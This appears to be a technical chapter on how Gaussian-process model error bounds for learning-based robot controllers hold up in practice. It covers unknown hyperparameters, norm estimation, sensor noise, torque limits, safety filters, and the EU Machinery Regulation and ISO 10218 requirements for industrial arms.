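The first simulation had no training data. It drew s and 1/ℓ at random, each with a mean of 0.05, and checked the error bound for a function that reaches 1.98. At s = 0.05 the bound is only about 0.3, so it fails over most of the region. Redrawing settings that contradicted the prior knowledge clearly reduced the violations but could not rule them out. The constraint on the largest value is loose because it relies on a generous upper limit for random functions. With ℓ = 20, any s above about 0.044 satisfies it, even though at s = 0.044 the stated maximum of 1.5 is 34 prior standard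 deviations away.

The second simulation used a function that is practically zero for positive x₂ and equals 2x₁ for negative x₂. All 20 measurements came from the half where it is practically zero, so they gave no evidence that the function could reach 8 on the other side. The constrained fit included this limit as prior knowledge, while the ordinary fit relied on the data alone. Again the constraints made the bound clearly more reliable, and since both fits used the same data, the improvement came from the engineer's knowledge.

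### Treating the length scale as unknown

Alexandre Capone, Armin Lederer and Sandra Hirche drop the assumption that the fitted length scale is correct. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, they start from a prior distribution over length scales, update it with the data, and find an interval from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains the true value with probability 1 − δ. They then compute σ with the shortest length scale ℓ′, which makes the uncertainty grow fastest away from the data. For one input, the factor in front of σ becomes

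√(ℓ″/ℓ′) · ( √β + 2‖y‖/σ_n )

where √β is the largest ordinary factor for any length scale in the interval. The term 2‖y‖/σ_n covers the difference between the estimates that two length scales produce. For the two equal pendulum readings and an interval from 0.5 to 2, the factor exceeds 50. Since gravity accelerates this pendulum by at most 1, the resulting bound is useless.

Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factor is very large, and they set β to 2 (1.41 standard deviations) in all their experiments. The experiments therefore test the choice of a shorter length scale, not the theorem. The table gives the share of test points outside the bound. A fully Bayesian GP averages its predictions over many length scales.

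| Data | Measurements | Standard GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Shorter length scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 13 inputs | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| House prices, 13 inputs | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| CO₂ at Mauna Loa, 1 input | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 11 inputs | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 21 inputs | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 21 inputs | 10,000 | 97% | not computed | 1% |

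If the model were correct and the test readings had no noise, about 16 percent of the points would lie outside the bound. The test readings do contain noise, which σ leaves out, so some of the violations are not model errors. Even so, the robot arm results are a serious warning about fitted length scales, and ten times as much data did not help the standard GP.

An engineer can run the same test by holding back some measurements and counting how many lie outside the bound. The result applies only to the region those measurements cover.

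### A norm that finite data cannot reveal

The norm-based bounds assume that the RKHS norm of f is at most B, instead of assuming that f is a random draw. Data can prove that B is too small but never that it is large enough. The smoothest function through the measurements has the smallest norm of any function that fits them, so the norm of f is at least that large. For the pendulum measured at angles 0 and 1, a function can match both readings and still have an extra bump of height 1 halfway between them. The bump adds a component with a norm of at least 5.7 (for ℓ = 1), so B = 2 excludes this function even though it fits the data.

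For some machines no B is large enough, for example when dry friction changes sign abruptly as a joint reverses direction. Under the squared exponential kernel, a change from 1 to −1 over a distance h requires a norm of at least about 2/h, which is 20 for h = 0.1 and 200 for h = 0.01, so a true jump has an infinite norm. This failure is easier to notice, because the norm of the interpolating function keeps growing as the engineer adds accurate measurements near the jump. One repair is to model the friction jump as a separate term and use the GP for the rest.

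In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues examined how researchers handle the problem in practice when using SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller while trying only settings it considers safe. As far as they could establish, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a hand-picked factor instead of a valid bound, so none kept its theoretical guarantee. Their list includes the 2019 work by Helwa, Heins and Schoellig on an industrial arm. A modern formula for the factor solves only half of the problem, because it still contains B.

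Their alternative guarantees safety with a Lipschitz constant instead of B. Engineers can often derive this constant from physics. For the pendulum, the slope of f is at most 1. If the noise is at most 0.1, the readings 0.10 at angle 0 and −0.80 at angle 1 imply that f is between −0.5 and −0.2 at angle 0.5, and between −2.0 and 2.2 at angle −2. The GP estimate is therefore wrong by at most 0.18 at angle 0.5 and 2.1 at angle −2, compared with 0.42 and 2.2 from the deterministic kernel bound with B = 2. The first interval is narrow because the readings differ by almost as much as the slope limit allows. With flatter data, the advantage would disappear. A Lipschitz constant is also an assumption about f where there are no data, but at least its unit has a physical meaning.

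### Estimating the norm anyway

Researchers have tried several methods of extrapolating the norm from data. In *PACSBO* (2024), Abdullah Tokmak, Thomas Schön and Dominik Baumann trained a neural network to predict the norm, using artificial functions with known norms. Its inputs are the norm of the current GP estimate and a measure of how densely the data cover the region. The prediction is plausible only if the real function resembles the artificial ones. Because the prediction can be too low, the method also computes an over-estimate of the norm with a statistical guarantee.

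*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also combines a neural network with a statistical guarantee that does not depend on the network's prediction. The algorithm generates random functions that agree with the data up to noise, computes their norms, and takes one of the largest as B. With 64 functions, B exceeds the true norm with probability 90 percent, at a confidence level of 99 percent. The theorem assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, but the user chooses that distribution. In one of the paper's illustrations, each function has 500 terms with coefficients mostly drawn between −1 and 1. With few measurements, its norm is typically around 13 whatever the machine does, and doubling the range of the coefficients roughly doubles the norm, so the user still has to guess the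 coefficients in order to set B.

Tokmak and colleagues' April 2026 work on sampled functions avoids the norm. In it, they describe the existing norm estimates as either heuristic or valid only on average over random functions.

A different approach came from Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. They compute the norm of the interpolating function on finer and finer grids. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the missing part of the squared norm shrinks as a power of the grid spacing h. One can therefore fit

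(squared norm on the grid) ≈ c − a h^b

and take √c as the estimate. A second algorithm extrapolates the successive increases and is meant to give an upper limit.

On 16 test cases with one input and a known finite norm, the intended upper limits were within 0.6 percent of the true values. Wenzel and colleagues write that these limits always held, but their table contains one exception. For sin(2πx) under the roughest kernel, the limit is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. This confirms that a finite grid cannot certify an upper limit, which is why they call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic".

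The method also requires exact function values. Suppose a constant function is measured at two inputs 0.01 apart, and noise makes the readings differ by 0.1. Interpolating them takes a norm of at least 10 under a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1. The control example in the paper avoids noise because its unknown function is the output of an optimization program for a chemical reactor, which a computer can evaluate exactly. A robot arm's acceleration cannot be evaluated exactly in this way. Dense grids also scale poorly. The two-dimensional tests used up to 81 points per axis, which would mean 43 million points for an arm with four states. The theory does not yet cover the squared exponential kernel, the usual choice in the stability proofs.

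### Noisy measurements of the state

The proofs assume exact measurements of the angle and velocity, and noise only in the acceleration. Suppose instead that the angle reading is wrong by at most ν₁ and the velocity reading by at most ν₂. The controller then evaluates both the learned model and the feedback at the wrong state. Substituting the wrong readings into the control law changes the limit on |r| from η/k_c to

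(η + L_μ ν)/k_c + λν₁ + (1 + λ/k_c) ν₂

where L_μ is the Lipschitz constant of the learned model and ν = √(ν₁² + ν₂²). The first term shrinks as the gain rises, but the others approach λν₁ + ν₂. With λ = 2, η = 1, L_μ = 1, ν₁ = 0.01 and ν₂ = 0.05, the limit is 0.099 for k_c = 40 and 0.073 for k_c = 400. Ten times the gain removes only a quarter of the limit. And if the noise is Gaussian, no fixed limit holds forever.

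State noise also damages the training data. If the engineer computes acceleration from the difference between two velocity readings 10 milliseconds apart, a velocity noise of 0.05 becomes an acceleration noise of 7.1, seven times the largest effect of gravity on the pendulum. Neighbouring differences share a reading, so their errors are correlated, but the Bayesian bound requires independent noise. Teutsch and colleagues have a version of their bound that allows correlated sub-Gaussian noise, but it still assumes exact inputs and noise with a known mean. An accelerometer with an unknown offset of 0.1 leaves a model error of 0.1 however much data it collects.

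Errors in the inputs also cause a bias. If the velocity readings scatter around the true value, the GP learns a smoothed version of f, in which the jump in dry friction at zero velocity becomes a gradual slope. More data make the estimate of this smoothed curve more precise but don't remove the bias.

Holding the joint still shows how much the readings scatter, but it doesn't show a constant offset. A filter reduces the scatter but adds delay, which causes another problem.

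### Limits on the input

Consider

ẋ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

If x is above 1, ẋ is positive for every permitted input, so no controller can bring the state back, even with a perfect model. From 1.1, the state reaches 2 after 2.3 seconds even under full opposing input. A global guarantee is therefore impossible. A model error of up to η shrinks the safe region, because in the worst case the error pushes the state outward. The state is then certain to return only if |x| starts below 1 − η, and if η is 1 or more, no starting state is certain to return.

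Umlauft and Hirche assume that the input can take any value, but a real motor has limits. Suppose the pendulum's motor can accelerate the joint by at most 3, and countering gravity may take up to 1 of that, leaving 2 for the feedback. A joint at rest with an angle error e₁ needs a feedback command of k_cλ|e₁|. With λ = 1, the control law therefore stays within the limit for starts up to 1 radian from the target if k_c = 2, but only up to 0.1 radians if k_c = 20. The higher gain makes both the ultimate bound and the region of permitted starts ten times smaller.

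A joint that starts further out may still come back, since its motor is stronger than gravity, but the proof with V = r²/2 no longer shows that it will. While the motor is at its limit, V is certain to fall only if λ|e₂| is below the spare acceleration of 2.

Saturation is easy to detect, because the controller can compare its command with the limit. To restore the proof, the engineer can restrict the starting states to a level set of V in which the command stays within the limit, and choose references that leave enough torque for feedback.

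### An input that pushes the wrong way

When the factor g that multiplies the input is unknown, the gain condition from the section on the proof requires limits on the ratio between the true g and its estimate, and the estimate must have the right sign. If a motor is wired in reverse, feedback that should reduce the error amplifies it. For ẋ = −u and u = −4x, a state that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 after about 1.2 seconds, and a higher gain makes it diverge faster.

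A small test push reveals the sign of g at one state, but the sign can change elsewhere. A quadrotor's thrust lifts it when it is upright and pulls it down when it is upside down. At a tilt of 90 degrees, the thrust has no vertical effect, so a controller that divides by g would produce an infinite command. Umlauft and Hirche exclude such systems by assuming that g is positive everywhere. They also prove that a suitable prior mean keeps the learned ĝ positive if all the measured values of g are positive, which prevents division by zero in the controller but doesn't guarantee that the true g is positive.

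If the sign of the input gain is constant but unknown, an adaptive controller can use a *Nussbaum gain*, which alternates between positive and negative values of growing magnitude until the error shrinks. The state may first move far in the wrong direction, so this method is a poor choice for a system operating near people.

### Slow motors and sampled commands

The equation for ṙ assumes that the motor produces the commanded torque immediately and that the controller updates it continuously. To isolate these effects, take a joint without gravity and a perfect model. If the torque follows the command with a time constant T, the error converges only if

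T < 1/k_c + 1/λ

Raising k_c alone does not violate this condition as long as T is below 1/λ. With two such lags in series, for example a motor and a filter on the measured state, the condition depends much more on the gain:

T < 2a/(a² + 4k_cλ), with a = k_c + λ

Sampling adds another condition. If a computer holds each command constant for a period T and the motor has no lag, the error converges only if T < 2/(k_c + λ). The table shows the limits for λ = 1.

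| Gain k_c | Largest time constant, one lag | Largest time constant, two equal lags | Longest sampling period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 s | 0.24 s | 0.40 s |
| 40 | 1.03 s | 0.045 s | 0.049 s |
| 400 | 1.00 s | 0.0049 s | 0.0050 s |

Close to these limits, the joint oscillates for a long time and the old radius is far too small, so a practical design has to stay well below them. Sampling also makes the cancellation slightly out of date, which adds at most L_μvT to the model error if the state moves at a speed of at most v.

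Such problems usually show up as oscillations that get worse when the gain goes up. An engineer can often find them in advance by measuring the motor's response to a sudden command.

One repair is to include the motor in the model. Capone and colleagues simulate a one-link arm whose input is the motor voltage, so the torque becomes a third state. They learn each of the three equations of motion with a GP. The controller uses *backstepping*, which computes a velocity that would reduce the angle error, then a torque that would produce this velocity, and finally a voltage that would produce the torque. The proof assumes that the effects of velocity on angle, torque on velocity, and voltage on torque are known. The GP training data must also include measurements of the torque's rate of change.

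The gains are proportional to the GP's uncertainty σ at each state and inversely proportional to the permitted error. With only ten data points and 100 random starts, the controller with shorter length scales kept the error within the permitted value of 1, while the controllers based on a standard GP and a fully Bayesian GP did not. It tracked better because shorter length scales make σ larger away from the data, which raises the gains. The simulation again used the hand-picked factor and placed no limit on the voltage.

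### When the plant changes

A learned model describes the machine as it was when the engineer collected the data. Suppose the engineer took 100 readings of the pendulum joint at the horizontal position, with a noise level of 0.1. The estimate there is close to the true value of −1, and σ is about 0.01. Then the joint picks up a load that changes the true value to −1.5 (ignoring the added inertia). σ stays at 0.01 because it depends only on where the measurements were taken, so the model error is now about 50 standard deviations.

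Ten new readings with the load move the estimate only to −1.05, because the GP gives every reading at the same state equal weight. The predicted uncertainty σ also falls slightly, even though the estimate is still wrong.

The event trigger of Umlauft and Hirche makes this worse. It requests a measurement when βσ(x) is at least k_c|r|. With k_c = 2, the load pushes |r| to 0.25, so k_c|r| is 0.5, while βσ is 0.07 for their β of 7. The trigger does not fire, and it becomes less likely to fire as the tracking error grows. The check from the start of this section does detect the problem, because |r| should be falling and isn't. Comparing new readings with the model also works, because even the first reading of −1.5 is five noise standard deviations from the prediction. Gradual wear takes longer to detect, and neither check can reveal a change at states the joint has not visited since the change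 occurred.

If changes in the plant can alter f by at most d̄, the simplest repair is to add d̄ to η, so the limit on |r| becomes (η + d̄)/k_c. This covers wind, payload and wear if d̄ is known, but learning cannot reduce d̄.

Another repair makes time an input of the GP, so that old readings count for less. For s = 1 and a time scale ℓ_t, a single reading of age a leaves a variance of at least

1 − exp(−a²/ℓ_t²)

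at the same state. After half a time scale, σ is back to 0.47. This suits slow wear, for which ℓ_t may be months. For wind that changes within seconds, the data become outdated almost as soon as the joint moves on.

### An adaptive layer on top of the GP

*L₁ adaptive control* handles faster changes by estimating the remaining disturbance directly. The controller predicts the state as the machine runs and uses the prediction error to quickly update its estimate of the disturbance. A low-pass filter removes the rapid part of that estimate before the controller subtracts it from the command.

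For the joint, suppose the estimate is practically instantaneous and the filter responds at a rate ω. If the remaining disturbance changes by at most D per second, the filter leaves at most D/ω of it uncompensated in the long run, so |r| ends up below any number above

D/(ω k_c)

The load in the last example adds at most 0.5 to the model error. If the joint turns at 1 radian per second, this error changes by at most 0.5 per second. With ω = 20, k_c = 2 and no other model error, the limit on |r| falls from 0.25 to 0.0125. If the joint is at rest when it suddenly picks up the load, |r| peaks at about 0.02 and then returns to zero.

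The adaptive layer also makes the loop more sensitive to lag, sampling and sensor noise. With an instantaneous estimate, the compensation equals ωr plus ωk_c times the integral of r, so the layer acts like an extra feedback gain of ω with an integral term. The joint in the example therefore reacts to these effects roughly as if its gain were 22 instead of 2. A faster filter tracks changes better but leaves less margin for them.

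Gahlawat, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, combine this layer with a GP. Their system is

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)(u + h(ξ, x))

where f and B are known and the GP learns the uncertainty h, which may depend on time or another known quantity ξ. They prove that the state stays in a tube around the planned trajectory, and they can compute the tube's width in advance. The guarantee covers the initial phase as well as the long run. The tube exists before the GP has learned anything, so a poor model cannot make the system unsafe. For a required robustness margin, adaptation alone can make the tube only so narrow, and a better GP model narrows it further by leaving less uncertainty to compensate. The motion planner can then choose faster routes closer to obstacles.

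Gahlawat and colleagues illustrate the method with quadrotors that move in a vertical plane. The closest flight evidence that learning helps comes from the Neural-Fly tests, where a neural-network controller beat L₁ control without a learned model in every wind condition.

The tube depends on known limits for the size of h and for how fast h changes with the state and with ξ, but not on the quality of the GP. If the true uncertainty exceeds these limits, the guarantee fails. A load that arrives instantly violates the limit on the rate of change, even though its effect on the joint was small in the simple calculation. The load also changes the joint's inertia and therefore B, which the theorem assumes is known. The theorem also assumes that h enters through the same channel as u, so it does not cover a gust that pushes a quadrotor in a direction its rotors cannot directly oppose.

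## What the bound does and does not say about safety

An ultimate bound limits the distance between a machine and its reference, so a machine can satisfy the bound and still hit a wall if the reference leads into it. To guarantee safety, the engineer also has to check that people, obstacles and joint limits lie outside the tube formed by all states within the bound of the reference.

### From joint angles to distances

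To check a joint limit, the engineer subtracts the error bound from the limit. If a joint must not turn beyond 1 radian and its angle error stays below 0.05 radians, its reference must stay below 0.95 radians. For an obstacle near the robot's hand, the engineer has to convert angles into distances.

For example, an arm that moves in a plane might have a shoulder, an elbow and two links of 1 m each. When the arm is stretched out, a shoulder error of 0.05 radians moves the hand by 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m, and the same error at the elbow moves it by another 0.05 m. The hand can therefore be about 0.15 m from its planned position. This is the worst posture; with the elbow bent at a right angle, the same errors move the hand by at most 0.11 m.

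If the controller keeps the term −λe₂ and uses the gains k_c = 4 and λ = 2, the angle error ends up within η/8. An accuracy of 0.05 radians then requires a model error of at most 0.4 rad/s² at each joint. The same proof only limits each velocity error to 0.2 rad/s. Even with the reference at rest, the hand of the stretched arm could then move at up to 0.6 m/s, which matters if it touches someone.

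### Before the bound takes effect

The ultimate bound applies only after the time T, and the error may be larger before then. Suppose V = eᵀPe and the larger eigenvalue of P is ten times the smaller one, as in the 2021 simulation by Lederer and colleagues. An initial error of 1 may then grow to √10, or about 3.2, without V rising.

The joint's error in that simulation grows less than the bound allows. With a perfect model, it grows by at most 46 percent, mostly because the joint picks up speed as it returns to the reference. But a velocity error also turns into an angle error. If the joint starts at the right angle but 1 rad/s too fast, its angle error reaches 0.16 radians. An error of this size at the shoulder moves the hand of the stretched arm by 0.32 m, about twice the radius of the tube in the example above.

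The level sets from the Lyapunov proof also limit this transient, because V never exceeds the larger of its starting value and the level of the final set. The simplest precaution is to start the reference at the joint's current angle and velocity. The error then starts at zero and never leaves the final level set, so the bound holds throughout. However, a sudden change of reference or an outside push can start a new transient.

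If the joint starts away from its reference, an exponential estimate gives a tube that narrows over time. The better choice of P from the section on the proof has V̇ ≤ −1.6(V − η²), and therefore

V(t) ≤ η² + (V(0) − η²) exp(−1.6t)

whenever V(0) is above η². For this V, the angle error is at most 0.155√V. The table applies the estimate to both joints of the arm, each starting at rest and 0.3 radians from its target, with η = 0.32. It assumes that the controller knows the arm's inertia and can treat the joints separately.

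| Time | Limit on each angle error | Limit on the hand's distance from its planned position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.32 rad | 0.95 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.22 rad | 0.65 m |
| 1 s | 0.15 rad | 0.45 m |
| 2 s | 0.08 rad | 0.24 m |
| 4 s | 0.05 rad | 0.15 m |

An engineer who used only the last row would let a person stand well inside the region the arm may cross in the first second.

### Is everything outside the final set safe?

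Lederer and colleagues (2019) draw the final set B in the workspace of a simulated arm with two links of unit length. They conclude that the remaining space "can be considered as safe", meaning that the arm will not be there.

The paper's figure caption restricts the guarantee to the time "after a transient phase", but the paper does not calculate how long this phase lasts or bound where the arm can go during it. B also moves with the reference, which swings back and forth, so a place outside B now may be inside it a second later. A person standing still therefore has to be outside every position that B takes.

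The published radius is also too small, because of the mistake in converting r to e. Under the repaired proof, with a gain of 7, λ = 1 and an error bound of 13.1σ, each angle error ends up within about 1.9σ, and the hand ends up within 5.6σ metres of its planned position. Keeping the hand within 0.15 m requires σ to be at most 0.027. At the paper's noise level of 0.1, this takes the equivalent of about 14 measurements at every state near the reference.

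The 81 training points cover only about 1 percent of the volume of the state space. Far from these points, σ approaches the prior standard deviation s. For s = 1, the bound at the hand is 5.6 m. No two points that the arm can reach are more than 4 m apart, so the bound does not exclude any part of the workspace.

A narrower version of the claim is correct. If the premises of the proof hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the arm never enters a place that lies outside the tube at every moment, including during the transient.

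### Methods that work with the constraints directly

Schoellig and colleagues separate stability, which concerns convergence, from safety, which they define as satisfying constraints at all times. A system can satisfy a constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Suppose a joint must not turn beyond 1 radian, and its motor can brake at 2 rad/s² after cancelling the learned model. At an angle of 0.8 radians and a speed of 1 rad/s, the joint is within its limit, but it needs 0.25 radians to stop and has only 0.2 left. If the model error can reach 0.4 rad/s², the engineer can count on only 1.6 rad/s² of braking, and the stopping distance could be as long as 0.31 radians.

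Safety therefore requires a set that lies within the constraints and is *forward invariant*, meaning that trajectories never leave it once they are inside. The level set in the Lyapunov proof is a forward invariant set centred on the reference. Other methods build the set from the constraints instead.

**Reachability analysis** looks for the largest such set by working backwards from the states that violate a constraint. For the joint moving towards its limit, the result is simple:

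x₁ + x₂²/3.2 ≤ 1

The number 3.2 is twice the guaranteed braking. Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to evaluate a grid of states. With 100 values per state variable, a single joint needs 10,000 grid points, a two-joint arm 100 million, and a seven-joint arm 10²⁸. The robust version assumes that the model error always takes the worst value allowed by η(x).

**Barrier functions** need no grid. The engineer chooses a function b that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and requires b to fall no faster than αb, with a positive constant α. A *safety filter* then changes the desired input as little as possible to meet this condition. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-Based Safety-Stability-Driven Control for Safety-Critical Systems under Model Uncertainties*, impose the condition for every model error within a GP's confidence interval. In terms of η, it becomes

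(predicted rate of change of b) − ‖∇b‖ η(x) ≥ −α b(x)

For the one-state system ẋ = u + d with |d| ≤ 0.4 and the constraint x ≤ 1, the filter with b = 1 − x and α = 2 allows inputs up to 2(1 − x) − 0.4. This limit is zero at x = 0.8, so the controller cannot push the state any closer to 1. A tracking controller with a gain of 2 has an ultimate bound of 0.2, so its reference must also stay below 0.8. The margin is η/α for the filter and η/k_c for the tracking controller. But the filter keeps the state safe from every start in the safe set, and it leaves moderate inputs unchanged when the state is far from the constraint boundary.

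The guarantee by Zheng and colleagues has two gaps. They suggest intervals of two or three standard deviations for 95.5 and 99.7 percent confidence, but these confidence levels hold only at a single state, not across all states at once. They also allow violations of the safety condition at a very high penalty, so that the optimizer always finds a solution. This puts safety ahead of tracking, but the controller still violates the condition when the motor is too weak to satisfy it. They tested the method in a simulation of a car that follows human-driven cars.

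Safety and tracking can also conflict. Li and Sun call a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition *compatible* if some input satisfies both. Suppose the target in the one-state system is 0.9. The controller needs an input above 0.4 to be certain of moving x up towards the target, but the filter allows such an input only while x is below 0.6. With a perfect model, some input would satisfy both conditions all the way to the target. Li and Sun resolve such conflicts by relaxing the Lyapunov condition, so the state stays safe but may never reach its target.

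At every step, a predictive safety filter searches for a backup trajectory that ends in a small set where a simple controller can keep the system safe, instead of computing a large safe set in advance. If such a trajectory exists after the desired input, the filter passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the input that makes a backup trajectory possible. Robust predictive control imposes similar constraints, but it computes the input itself instead of correcting a proposed one.

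Both predictive methods use the model error bound to tighten the constraints along the planned trajectory. In the one-state system, the prediction can be wrong by 0.4 after one second, and the error keeps growing. If a feedback controller with a gain of 2 tracks the plan, the state stays within 0.2 of it. This bound follows from the tube argument, with the plan as the reference. There is no transient because each plan starts at the measured state.

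| Method | How it uses the model error bound | Where the bound must hold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking tube | To set the tube's radius | In the tube and in the level set of the starting error | Checking the reference against all obstacles |
| Barrier function | To reduce the guaranteed rate of change of b | In the safe set, above all near its boundary | Finding a valid b |
| Reachability | To limit a worst-case disturbance | Throughout the region of interest | Computation that grows exponentially with the number of states |
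| Predictive safety filter | To tighten constraints along the backup trajectory | Around each backup trajectory and in its final set | Optimization at every step |
| Robust predictive control | To tighten constraints along the plan | Around each plan and in its final set | Optimization at every step, which also has to achieve the task |

None of these methods protects against an invalid η.

### When an ultimate bound is the better tool

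A tracking tube suits a machine that repeats a known motion in a fixed workspace, such as an arm behind a fence. The engineer can check the clearance once, before the machine runs. The controller remains a single formula, and the method needs no grid, so it is still practical for an arm with seven joints.

The bound also guarantees accuracy, which a barrier function does not, since an arm that stands still can satisfy every safety constraint without doing its task. To insert a part into a hole, for example, the engineer needs to know how close the hand will get to its target. The formula for the bound's radius shows this, and also how much a higher gain or more data would reduce the radius.

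The tube is less useful if a person can walk into the workspace or an operator chooses the reference during the task, because the clearance check would then have to be repeated continuously. A safety filter does this as it runs, if its constraints include the person's position. It can also account for torque limits when it chooses an input, whereas the basic tracking proof assumes that the motor can deliver any command.

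### What an assessor could use

Functional safety engineers usually rate a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and δ is not such a rate. Dividing δ by the arm's planned life does not turn it into one. With δ = 0.01 and a planned life of 10,000 hours, a manufacturer would report one failure per million hours, but the arm may leave its tube in the first hour if the error bound is invalid. The calculation would also make the arm look safer the longer the manufacturer planned to use it.

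A very small δ is weak evidence of safety too, because choosing one barely widens the bound (see the section on error bounds). Most of the remaining risk lies in the premises, such as the choice of kernel, which δ does not cover. An assessor therefore learns more from the evidence for those premises than from δ.

The radius is more useful, because tests can show it to be wrong. An assessor can record the tracking error, including during the transient, and compare it with the stated limit. If the error exceeds the limit even once, the bound is invalid for that machine. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a wide bound can hold even when the model has large errors.

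Testing δ is much harder. Repeated runs of one machine don't count as separate trials, because they share the same model. To show with 95 percent confidence that the bound fails on at most 1 percent of machines, an assessor would need to test 299 independently trained machines and see no failures.

A manufacturer can avoid relying on the proof alone by adding a separate monitor that stops the arm when it leaves the tube. The clearance must then include the stopping distance. If the shoulder turns the stretched arm at 1 rad/s, the hand moves at 2 m/s and travels another 0.3 m while braking steadily to a stop over 0.3 seconds. Adding the 0.15 m tube brings the clearance to at least 0.45 m, plus the distance the arm travels before the monitor reacts. The ultimate bound still helps the engineer set a threshold that the arm rarely crosses in normal operation.

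### The EU Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robots but largely excludes road vehicles, aircraft and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

One of its annexes lists product categories with special assessment procedures, including safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A third party must assess products in these categories, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A learned tracking controller would seem to qualify if the manufacturer relies on its tube to protect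 people.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out. The term clearly covers a controller that adds data while it runs, but whether it also covers a model that stays fixed after training is an open question.

The Regulation has several requirements for such machines:

- The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space".
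- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety-related decisions, with retention for one year.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase.
- The risk assessment must include hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, if they are foreseeable when it goes on the market.

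An ultimate bound could help show compliance with the requirement on movement space if the whole tube, including the transient, fits inside that space. The requirement contains no exception for a transient phase and no permitted failure probability. However, under a general clause in the same annex, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. For online learning, the common Lyapunov function of Umlauft and Hirche gives one bound that covers every version of the model.

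These rules will change again. In July 2026 the European Union exempted machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission is also preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. It had provisionally released four chapters, according to IBF Solutions' status page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026. According to the same page, the guide's editorial group had not fully approved the text on AI-supported safety functions.

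The new edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025), has no reference to machine learning or self-changing control in its table of contents, introduction or list of main changes. The contents do include software-based limits on motion, speed monitoring, speed and separation monitoring for work near people, and a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

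ISO treats the robot in this standard as partly completed machinery and covers its integration into a work cell in a second part. The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. Similarly, a tracking bound for the bare arm does not cover the arm with a tool attached. A tool that extends 0.3 m beyond the hand increases the bound from 0.15 m at the hand to 0.18 m at the tip, and its weight changes the dynamics the controller has learned.
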